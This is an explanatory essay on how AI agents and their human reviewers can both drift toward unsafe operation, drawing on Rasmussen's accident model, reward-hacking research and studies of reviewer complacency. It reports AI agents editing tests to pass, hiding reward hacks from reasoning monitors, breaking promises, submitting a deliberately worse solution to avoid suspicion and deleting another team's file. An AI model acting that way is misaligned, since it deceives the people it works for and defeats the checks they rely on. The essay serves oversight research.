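# How AI systems and their human overseers can drift together toward unsafe operation

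## Rasmussen's model and what it means for two parties to drift together

An AI agent is a language model with tools. It can read and edit files, run commands and work through a series of steps without a person writing each instruction. Agents make mistakes, some of them expensive, so the organisations that use them usually have people approve or review the work. This oversight can weaken in two ways. Training can teach a system to earn its reward in ways that the checks miss, and reviewers who are busy and reassured by a long run without trouble can come to check less. *Joint drift* means that an AI system and its overseers both move toward unsafe operation in the same period, whether or not either causes the other to do so.

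Suppose a developer needs a failing test to pass before a release that afternoon. A coding agent works on the problem and stops every minute or so to ask permission to run a command or change a file. The developer is busy with other work and keeps clicking "approve". At some point the agent edits the test instead of the faulty code. The test passes, and the developer approves the result too.

Both parties are under pressure here. If the agent's training rewarded passing tests, then weakening a test earned as much as fixing the fault, and was often easier. The developer has a deadline and wants the task finished, which is awkward in someone whose job at that moment is to say no. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents ask their own users for approval, so that one person has to be customer and supervisor at once. According to Anthropic's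 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of that company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and the prompts ask developers for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the 97% does not by itself show carelessness. (Anthropic has since made an automated check the default for many users, so in many sessions a model now sits where the developer sat.)

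Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about these decisions. Participants said that how closely they check an agent's work depends on how much they trust the agent, how important the task is, how much time they have and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. This is decent evidence that people check less closely under pressure. It is weaker evidence of drift, because drift requires the same people to check less over time, and the study asked each participant about their habits only once.

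An *overseer* is a person who approves, reviews or monitors an AI system's work and can stop or correct it. A *shortcut* is behaviour that earns reward or approval without doing what the user or developer wanted. Researchers also call it reward hacking, and editing the test is an example. The *catch rate* is the share of actual faults that checking detects. Overseers cannot work out their catch rate from their own records, because those records leave out the faults they missed. Someone has to plant faults and count how many are caught. Anthropic had a clearly dangerous command swapped into one prompt shown to each of 1,053 paid testers, and 13.6% of them refused it. That is a catch rate for one kind of fault, among people who were not working on their own code.

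### The 1997 model

The standard account of this kind of movement comes from accident research that predates language models. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, looked back on decades of this research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. His group began by designing safety systems for hazardous plants. Accident records then led them to study operators, then the people who planned the work, and then managers and legislators. He concluded that combining separate models of each level would not describe how the whole system behaves. He proposed modelling the pressures on behaviour instead of the individual errors.

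The model begins with a *space of possibilities*, the different ways a job can be done. Instructions always leave some details open, such as the timing, the means and what to do when three other tasks are under way, and workers decide these themselves. Rasmussen observed that civil servants can go on strike simply by working to rule, and that even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions, often quite rationally. So departing from the written procedure is normal and not in itself a sign of danger. The danger depends on where in the space the work is being done.

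Three boundaries enclose the space. If work crosses the first, it costs so much that the organisation fails. If it crosses the second, the workload is more than people will accept. The third is the *boundary of acceptable performance*, past which the work no longer functions safely.

Within these limits, people experiment with their methods and adapt them to local conditions. Rasmussen compared this variation to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. It would have no overall direction without two *gradients*, steady pressures that make one direction of change easier or better rewarded than others. The *effort gradient* comes from workers, who find and keep less laborious ways of doing the job. The *cost gradient* comes from management, which wants the job done more cheaply. The first pushes the work away from overload, the second pushes it away from economic failure, and together they push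 it toward the remaining limit, the boundary of acceptable performance. Rasmussen called this a migration toward the boundary, and it can happen without anyone wanting less safety.

He gave no equation, but a toy calculation shows why even a weak gradient is enough. Suppose each small change in working practice moves a team one step toward the boundary with probability 0.55 and one step away from it with probability 0.45. After 100 changes, the average team is 10 steps closer, with a standard deviation of about 10 steps, and nearly one team in five is no closer than when it started. An observer could easily mistake this drift for noise. After 10,000 changes, the average team is 1,000 steps closer, with a standard deviation of only about 100. The average grows in proportion to the number of changes, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so the drift eventually far exceeds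 the random variation unless something counteracts it.

In Rasmussen's model, safety campaigns push back with a *counter-gradient* that holds the work at a perceived boundary some distance inside the real one, to preserve a margin for error. He was not very hopeful about campaigns, because they work only while they keep up the pressure. The effort and cost gradients remain after people have learned the lesson. He was also wary of widening the margin by technical means, since people adapt to the extra room and use it up (anti-lock brakes are among his examples). If the new design also makes the loss of control more abrupt, it can leave everyone worse off. He thought it more promising to make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it.

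Rasmussen's model gives a mechanism for drift and the direction in which work will tend to move, but not the speed, which has to be estimated some other way. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, calls the model qualitative and proposes an instrument for software that would track how activity shifts between components. It would also calculate which declared limit the system is approaching and how much more change would reach it. Krasnovsky leaves it to further work to test whether decisions made with such an instrument would reduce violations.

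Rasmussen's model applies directly to a human overseer. Skimming saves effort and approving quickly saves money, while the harm from a bad approval may come weeks later or fall on someone else. The model applies to an AI system only by analogy, because the system does not get tired or paid. Training does, however, try out many variants of behaviour and strengthen those that score well, which provides both the variation and the gradient in Rasmussen's model. Whether that gradient leads toward behaviour that checks miss is an empirical question that his paper cannot settle.

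### Layered defences and the Zeebrügge ferry

Designers of dangerous systems use several safeguards, so that an accident requires all of them to fail at once. They call this defence in depth. In an earlier paper, *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen identified a weakness in this practice. The very low accident probabilities hold only if the faults are causally independent, and because a layered system tolerates single faults, it gives no sign when one occurs. People can drive through Paris at rush hour because they see their mistakes at once and correct them, whereas a technician who leaves a backup valve shut sees no effect.

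If two independent safeguards each fail on one occasion in 100, both fail together on one occasion in 10,000. If one has already stopped working and nobody has noticed, the true figure is one in 100, while the design documents still give one in 10,000. How long a failure lasts matters as much as how often it happens. A backup that breaks once a year is out of action about 0.3% of the time if someone finds the break within a day, and about 8% of the time if it takes a month. This is why Rasmussen expected more from finding such hidden errors sooner than from making fewer of them. An AI system's work can contain the same kind of error, a *silent fault*, which produces no visible sign of failure and is found only by deliberate checking.

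If breaking one defence has, in Rasmussen's words, "no immediate, visible effect", no single actor can tell from experience how much safety margin is left. How far one actor can safely go depends on how much others have already weakened the defences. The developer in the opening example can skim the agent's changes without much danger as long as the tests are sound. Once the agent has weakened the tests, the same skimming is dangerous, even though nothing on the developer's screen has changed.

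His main illustration was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrügge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. The British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, puts the deaths at 193; the formal investigation that September had confirmed 188. Rasmussen drew a causal tree with branches in six areas: vessel design, harbour design, cargo management, passenger management, traffic scheduling and the operation of the ship. The ferry was less stable because a shipyard had added equipment, truck companies routinely sent excess loads and it carried excess passengers. Management had transferred the ship to Zeebrügge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the docking procedure changed. Time pressure, standing orders and the crew's working patterns encouraged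 unsafe habits in carrying out the new procedure. People in each area were economising on their own part of the business, and none of them could see the state of the other defences.

Rasmussen argued that the conditions for an accident of this kind are already in place before the act that sets it off. If somebody had prevented that act, some other ordinary variation would probably have caused the accident later. He said much the same of Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, where he read the court reports as showing a systematic migration under cost pressure rather than a coincidence of independent failures.

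All four cases were chosen because they were disasters, and a diligent investigator can find cut corners in most organisations, including those that never have a disaster. The cases show convincingly how several small shortcuts can combine to cause an accident, but they cannot show how often migration ends in one, or how often people notice in time and step back.

Safety researchers have since applied the idea to AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that systems tend to migrate toward higher risk, and that this movement is predictable enough to prevent or detect. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyse a coding agent at a generic AI company, treating the developers, the monitoring and the company's policies as part of the system along with the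 model. They conclude that routine variation in daily practice can gradually make safeguards less well calibrated and less independent of one another. They also found that developers' published safety frameworks list controls such as sandboxes and access rules without specifying who maintains the policy behind each one. Code review looks at changes one at a time, so those policies could weaken slowly while every change passes review, which is similar to the problem at Zeebrügge. The analysis rests on public documents, and a real company may well have someone maintaining these policies whom it has not mentioned.

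### Three senses of "together"

"Joint drift" is not an established term. Safety science has Rasmussen's migration and the sociologist Scott Snook's "practical drift", the gradual departure of local practice from written procedure, and the literature on AI oversight has its own names for related phenomena. These accounts tend to overlook how one party's drift relates to the other's. That relationship can take three forms, which differ in what would happen if one party were kept from drifting.

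In *parallel drift*, both sides move, but neither moves because of the other. Often both have a common cause. A company in a hurry may train its agent on whatever tasks are quick to score and also double each reviewer's workload. Even if the company could hold the reviewers' catch rate constant, the agent would keep acquiring shortcuts at the same pace. Zeebrügge is mostly a case of parallel drift. The people who overloaded the ferry and the people who hurried its crew were under the same commercial pressure, and little in the causal tree suggests that either group cut corners because the other did.

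In *one-way influence*, one side's movement changes the other's but is not changed in return. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes something close to this. The paper is an outside critique of Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to do severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers describe several routes to harm, including "precursor pathways". In one version, staff come to rely too much on a deployed model, the company's safety infrastructure weakens as a result, and a successor model later exploits the gap. The deployed model changes the organisation, but the organisation's laxity does not make that model any worse. These pathways are hypothetical, since the reviewers arrived at them by brainstorming and analysis.

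A *reinforcing loop* is the strong form of drifting together, in which each side's movement causes more movement by the other. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a loop, which they label "potential", could form if developers treat careless approvals as evidence of success and train on them. Establishing a loop requires evidence that each side influences the other, in the same setting and over the same period. Good evidence for only one direction, however much there is, establishes only one-way influence.

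These distinctions would be pedantic if only a loop could do serious damage. But parallel drift is bad enough already.

### How parallel drift compounds

If an agent takes a shortcut in a share *s* of tasks and overseers catch a share *c* of those shortcuts, then the escape rate, the share of tasks in which a shortcut gets past the overseers, is *s* × (1 − *c*). For example, if the agent takes shortcuts in 2% of tasks and overseers miss half of them, the escape rate is 1%. It rises to 2% if the agent takes shortcuts twice as often, to 1.8% if overseers miss 90% of them, and to 3.6% if both happen.

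| Per 1,000 tasks | Shortcuts | Share missed | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| More shortcuts only | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Less checking only | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Both | 40 | 90% | 36 |

The change in the agent alone adds 10 escapes, and the change in the overseers alone adds 8. Together they add 26, which is 8 more than the sum of their separate effects. The extra 8 arise because the overseers' new inattention also applies to the agent's 20 additional shortcuts, and overseers now miss an additional 40 percentage points of them (20 × 0.40 = 8). The calculation doesn't require a causal link between the two changes, so the result would be the same if the agent's developer and the overseers' manager had never heard of each other.

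A miss rate of 90% is at least not absurd, since the testers in Anthropic's study missed 86% of the planted commands. But people may catch shortcuts in real work at a different rate than dangerous commands in a test environment.

The same formula illustrates the point about layered defences. Suppose a company tolerates escapes in 1% of tasks. If the agent takes shortcuts in 2% of tasks, its overseers can miss up to half of them and stay within the limit. If the agent's share rises to 4%, the boundary for overseers drops to a quarter, and those who still miss half are past it even though they work the same way as before.

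The product is exact only if the catch rate is measured on actual faults, rather than inferred from people's average attentiveness across tasks. Salerno and colleagues found that people look harder at important work. Suppose half the tasks are routine, with shortcuts in 3% of them and overseers missing 80% of those shortcuts, and the other half are important, with shortcuts in 1% and overseers missing 20%. Averaged over tasks, the shortcut rate is 2% and the chance of a miss is 50%, which suggests 10 escapes per 1,000 tasks. The actual number is 13, because shortcuts are more common in the tasks people check less carefully. An agent and its overseers can therefore do worse than their averages imply, again without either influencing the other.

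Because the two trends multiply, escapes can rise faster than either party's behaviour seems to explain, so such a rise is not evidence of a loop. Evidence of influence has to show that people check less because of how the system has behaved, or that the system takes more shortcuts because of how people have checked. Joint drift in the parallel sense requires only the two trends. Whether AI systems and their overseers drift together in either of the stronger senses is an open question, and each direction of influence needs its own evidence.

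## How reward pressure moves an AI system toward what its checks miss

Even if checks catch each kind of fault as often at the end of a year as at the start, the AI system may still move toward faults they miss, because developers train agents on tasks by reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and a *grader* scores each one. The grader may be a set of tests, another model or a person's rating. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make what the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely and what it did in low-scoring attempts less likely. Only the score determines which behavior is reinforced. If the model edits a test instead of fixing the code and the grader misses it, training reinforces test-editing just as it would have reinforced a real repair.

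Training cannstrengthen a shortcut that the system never tries during training. This gives only a little protection, because a long training run includes so many attempts that even rare behaviour will appear in some of them. An overseer who catches a shortcut after release does not affect the training updates unless the developer trains on users' approvals.

### When a shortcut pays

Let an honest attempt earn *h* on average, where *h* is below 1 because honest attempts sometimes fail. A shortcut earns 1 if the grader misses it and costs *P* if the grader catches it. If the grader catches a share *c* of shortcuts, the average shortcut earns

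(1 − *c*) × 1 − *c* × *P* = 1 − *c*(1 + *P*)

This is more than *h*, so that the shortcut pays, when

*c* < (1 − *h*) / (1 + *P*)

With *h* = 0.7 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 0.3 / 2, or 15%. If the grader catches 10% of shortcuts, a shortcut earns 0.8 on average and training favours it over honest work. If the grader catches 20%, the average falls to 0.6 and training makes shortcuts rarer.

| Average score of honest work (*h*) | Penalty (*P*) | Shortcut pays below a catch rate of |
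|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 40% |

The harder the task, the more shortcuts a grader has to catch. If honest work nearly always succeeds, catching one shortcut in 40 is enough, but if honest work succeeds one time in five, the grader has to catch two in five. This is a problem because hard tasks are often hard to check as well. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) makes the related point that this kind of gaming limits the use of reinforcement learning to teach abilities that people cannot easily verify.

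A larger penalty lowers the threshold but never brings it to zero, so a shortcut that the grader never catches is worth taking at any penalty. If the grader sometimes mistakes honest work for a shortcut, a larger penalty also lowers *h*.

The 15% threshold applies to each kind of shortcut separately, so an average catch rate over all kinds can be very misleading. Suppose that 1,000 attempts include 980 honest ones, 16 crude shortcuts that the grader catches 90% of the time, and 4 subtle ones that it catches 5% of the time. The grader catches 73% of all shortcuts, far above the threshold. But with *h* = 0.7 and *P* = 1 as before, a subtle shortcut earns 0.9 on average, more than the 0.7 for an honest attempt, while a crude one earns −0.8.

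Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a behaviour, relative to honest work, by *e* raised to the difference in average score. This is a standard simplification of such updates. The multiplier is about 0.22 for crude shortcuts and 1.22 for subtle ones.

| Per 1,000 attempts | Crude shortcuts | Subtle shortcuts | Grader catches | Grader misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16 | 4 | 14.6 | 5.4 |
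| After 5 rounds | 0 | 11 | 0.6 | 10.4 |
| After 10 rounds | 0 | 29 | 1.5 | 27.8 |
| After 20 rounds | 0 | 182 | 9.1 | 173 |

After one round, shortcuts of both kinds together have dropped from 2% of attempts to under 1%, so a developer who checked at that point would see an improvement. Then the subtle kind takes over. The number of rounds isn't meaningful because the size of each step is arbitrary, and a real model has far more than two shortcuts available. But the order of events carries over to real training, where the shortcuts that the grader catches disappear first and the ones it misses grow in their place.

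In this example, the grader's overall catch rate falls from 73% to 5% even though nobody changed the grader. A falling catch rate is therefore not by itself evidence that the people or programs doing the checking have become less thorough. In the escape formula *s* × (1 − *c*), *s* describes the agent's behaviour and *c* describes the checking, but reward pressure alone can change both.

### Shortcuts that disappear from the written reasoning

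Google produced something close to this by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers search this text for signs of shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Over the run, features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common, while terms related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

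If those features track the number of hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). A monitor that relied only on open mentions in the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of hacks at the start and 64% at the end. Someone who measured hacking by counting these mentions would have reported a large improvement.

In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, which might have happened anyway, and all of the evidence comes from one small run. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

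The penalty made certain words less probable. A model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it in its reasoning, and the update rewarded both. This explains the result without assuming that the model intended to deceive.

### Learning what graders reward

A model can learn shortcuts one at a time. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. The paper focuses more on a broader tendency, *reward-seeking*, in which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to whatever it believes the grader rewards. Such a model does not need to stumble on each gap in the checks separately. It is also hard to identify, because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned model as long as the grader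 rewards what the developer wants.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore set up cases where the grader rewarded one coding style and people preferred another. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents styled as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python) and users or company leaders who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. Both copies then wrote code. The *grader gap* is how often the first copy used list comprehensions minus how often the second did, so it is positive if the copies favoured the style their grader was said to reward. The researchers used training documents instead of describing the grader in a prompt because a capable model may disbelieve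 the prompt or recognise it as a test.

They applied the method to successive checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. The fuller account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), averages the results over three coding-style features and 14 evaluations. The gap in the grader's favour trended upward during training. The gap stayed comparatively flat when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

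Coding style is harmless, so the researchers ran a second experiment on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. A late checkpoint broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

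These figures show that the model's honesty came to depend more on what it believed the grader wanted, not that the model became less honest over the run. The early checkpoint broke the promise well over 40% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, and the researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest. The size of the trend varied between evaluations, and the public version of o3 had been through safety training that these checkpoints lacked.

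To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to reward-hack. Its grader gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second model, Kimi K2.5, where the training to hack had been less effective. So the gap seems to measure something real about how a model relates to its grader.

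One possible reason for the trend is that reward-seeking, or doing what the grader rewards, works in almost every training task, whereas a trick such as skipping tests works in only a few. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. If this is right, adding more kinds of task to discourage narrow tricks could encourage reward-seeking.

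Models sometimes reason about getting caught. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. It is hard to describe this as anything but concealment. But the threshold does not depend on motive, and a habit that scores well spreads in the same way whether or not it is calculated.

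### Can a model with fixed weights drift?

One objection is that a deployed model cannot drift, because its weights usually stay fixed after release. With fixed weights, the same input gives the same range of outputs in May as it did in March, however many shortcuts users have overlooked in between.

The objection is correct about the weights, but an AI system's behaviour can also change within a task and from one release to the next. Within a task, the model's output depends on everything in its context, such as instructions, files, earlier messages and stored notes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first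 round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone.

Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it cheated. Cheating also carried over to new work. When Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among those who had previously seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

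These large effects occurred without any training, though Vaid designed the setting to make copying possible. A developer can presumably undo most of this kind of change by clearing the record, but that gets harder when agents keep what they have learned. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term "mis-evolution" for the way agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools.

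The threshold applies across training updates, which change the weights. The Google run and the o3 checkpoints are evidence about this timescale. At each release, the developer replaces one set of weights with another, often under the same product name. Users may notice little difference and keep the checking habits they formed with the old model, even if the new one takes different shortcuts.

The objection does place a limit on any loop between a system and its overseers. Skimming an agent's work on Tuesday cannot change the weights of the model the reviewer uses on Wednesday. It can leave a bad example in the files or the agent's memory, but it can affect the weights only through further training. The reviewer's habits might change over a few weeks in which the weights stay the same.

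### Training can also push the other way

None of this makes the movement toward shortcuts inevitable. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal considered what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which would make it nearly inevitable if true. It holds that an aligned system, one that pursues what its developers intend, will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if the developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, unreliable measures. The hypothesis is broader than the threshold argument because it also covers random changes that no grader rewarded.

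Clymer and colleagues cite the familiar problem that a language model trained for long enough against a fixed reward model (a model that scores outputs) learns to produce high-scoring words such as "wedding" and "family" whether or not they make sense. Researchers therefore limit the number of training steps. Clymer and colleagues also built a toy system with four parameters, in which a detector reports misalignment and training corrects it. Each correction improved the system's alignment but also made the detector slightly less reliable. Over time the detector exaggerated alignment more and more, and real alignment collapsed.

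The collapse did not happen when they added a penalty for making the detector unreliable. Real models might face such a penalty if a detector depends on internal representations that the model also needs for its work. Their small experiment with real models was inconclusive. LLaMA-70B barely drifted, while the misalignment of GPT-4o-mini rose and then fell. They also pointed out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developer had not trained to be honest or harmless, produced mostly benign reasoning. They guessed that the hypothesis is either wrong or not a problem in practice.

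Differences between current models support this doubt. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

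OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Højmark and colleagues note that every leading developer is scaling up reinforcement learning, yet the best models rarely cheat, so reward pressure does not make frequent cheating inevitable. The simplest explanation is that developers can train against shortcuts, and that some have done this far more successfully than others.

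The comparison does not show which methods worked. It is also a snapshot of models that differ in size and purpose, whereas drift is a change over time. The nearest thing to a before and after is the drop in the rate of shortcuts from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for its successor, Opus 5.5. The uncertainty is considerable, with a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%.

A more basic difficulty is that a test counts only the cheating it can detect, so a low score might partly reflect shortcuts too subtle for it to catch. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its figures on attempted cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids part of this problem by planting hacks that a program can reliably identify, though the resulting count covers only those hacks. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios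 private, which at least makes it harder for a developer to train on those particular scenarios.

Even if the low scores are genuine, they reflect continuing effort by the developers. In Rasmussen's terms, training against shortcuts is a counter-gradient, like a safety campaign. The original gradient remains in every new task where a shortcut the checks miss scores better than honest work, and it will act on the next model too.

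## How workload and a good record lead people to check less

A developer who caught most of an agent's shortcuts in June may miss most of them in December. The developer may be tired when a bad change appears, may have come to trust the agent after months without an incident, or may have written so little code since June that subtle faults no longer stand out.

Fatigue builds up within a session and mostly goes away after a night's sleep, while trust builds up over many sessions and persists overnight. Loss of skill takes the longest to develop, and extra effort doesn't make up for it, because people who cannot recognise a fault will miss it even when they look carefully.

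Overseers' trust depends on the AI system's *track record*, the history of successes and detected faults from which they judge it, whereas their fatigue depends mostly on how much reviewing they have to do. A bad system can tire them as much as a good one. If fatigue explains a fall in the catch rate, the fall isn't evidence that the system's behaviour influences its overseers.

### Experiments in flight simulators

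The classic experiments come from aviation research. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a PC flight simulation. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every 10 minutes.

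After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures, which Parasuraman and his co-authors called complacency. A routine whose performance kept changing may have given people a reason to keep checking. Tiredness is a poor explanation, because both groups had done the same work for the same time. High reliability isn't a complete explanation either, because some of the constant routines had low reliability.

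The effect disappeared when participants had nothing to do except watch the systems, and they detected failures very efficiently whatever the routine's reliability. So a steady record made detection worse only when other tasks competed for attention. This is a problem for overseeing coding agents, since much of the point of having one is to do other work while it runs.

Twenty minutes is too short a time to learn much about trust that builds up over weeks. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, came a little closer to that timescale. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures, and the researchers also tested whether people would detect a single failure of the automation over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, which got worse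 as people gained experience with the system and when the displays were more demanding to monitor. People trusted a more reliable system more and monitored it less well.

This doesn't prove that trust caused the poorer monitoring, because reliability might have affected each separately. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) also found that people who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation were worse monitors overall. That fits the trust explanation better, though it is still a correlation. The work is also weak as a replication, because it is Bailey's doctoral dissertation, supervised by Scerbo, and its two studies closely match the ones published later.

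*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that experts become complacent too and that simple practice does not fix this. The review also covers an overlapping problem, *automation bias*, which is the tendency to make errors by following a decision aid. Automation bias affects both individuals and teams, and training and instructions do not prevent it.

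A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments examined how people's performance changes as automation takes over more of a task. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much was automated and by how well people performed, then measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). With more automation, people tended to perform better while it worked (tau = +0.51) but worse after it broke down and they had to take over (tau = −0.34).

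The trade-off was much steeper in experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action, where tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. A coding agent is automated well beyond this point, since it selects its actions and usually carries them out. But the figures come from at most six experiments, and resuming a task after a breakdown is a different job from spotting a subtle fault in finished work. Jamieson and Skraaning regard the meta-analysis's selection of studies as reasonable, but they doubt that anyone can predict performance in complex workplaces from such experiments, and they suspect that simple and complex systems are fundamentally different. Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students, which is another reason for caution in applying the results to workplaces.

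### Faults that people rarely see

Reviewers can become worse at spotting faults when faults are rare, even if they do not trust the system at all. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published an experiment modelled on the X-ray screening of airport baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when about one in a hundred did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the same result as a fourfold rise in the miss rate, and notes that breast cancer in Australia is rarer still, at about 115 cases per 100,000 people.

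Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have since found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. Attempts to reduce the effect have mostly been disappointing.

A better AI system makes faults rarer, which should make each remaining fault easier to miss. This reduces the benefit of the better system but does not cancel it. Suppose an agent improves from faults in 10% of tasks to faults in 1%, and people miss faults at the rates in the baggage figures. Per 1,000 tasks, the number of faults falls tenfold, from 100 to 10, and the number that people miss falls about fivefold, from 16 to 3.

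Reviewers can let many faults through if faults become common again while they are still searching as though faults were rare. If the next version of the agent is back at 100 faults per 1,000 tasks and reviewers still miss 30%, 30 faults get through, nearly twice as many as at the start. The number missed therefore depends on how long reviewers take to readjust. Warning them may not be enough, because in experiments that separated what people had seen from what they knew was coming, their past experience caused the effect.

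One early explanation for these misses was that people who rarely see a target become readier to decide that there isn't one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) considered a more familiar explanation, that people's minds wander. Its 60 participants each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else.

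Participants were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. Mind wandering is probably not the whole explanation, because people decided faster that a display contained no target when targets were rare, but more slowly when their minds wandered. Participants also had to judge their own attention after the fact, which is not easy to do well.

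If this carries over to code review, a manager can't tell from speed alone whether a reviewer is paying attention, because a reviewer who takes a long time may be studying the change or thinking about something else.

### What 1,053 testers approved

The testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of the planted commands. Anthropic's *automated reviewer*, a model that checks another model's actions in place of a person, blocked 89% of the same commands.

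Anthropic reports how often each side caught a command that the other missed, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this study, having a person check whatever the automated reviewer let through would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer let through, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked. If the testers and the reviewer had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Commands that were hard for one to catch were apparently harder than average for the other too, which weakens the case for treating them as independent layers of defence.

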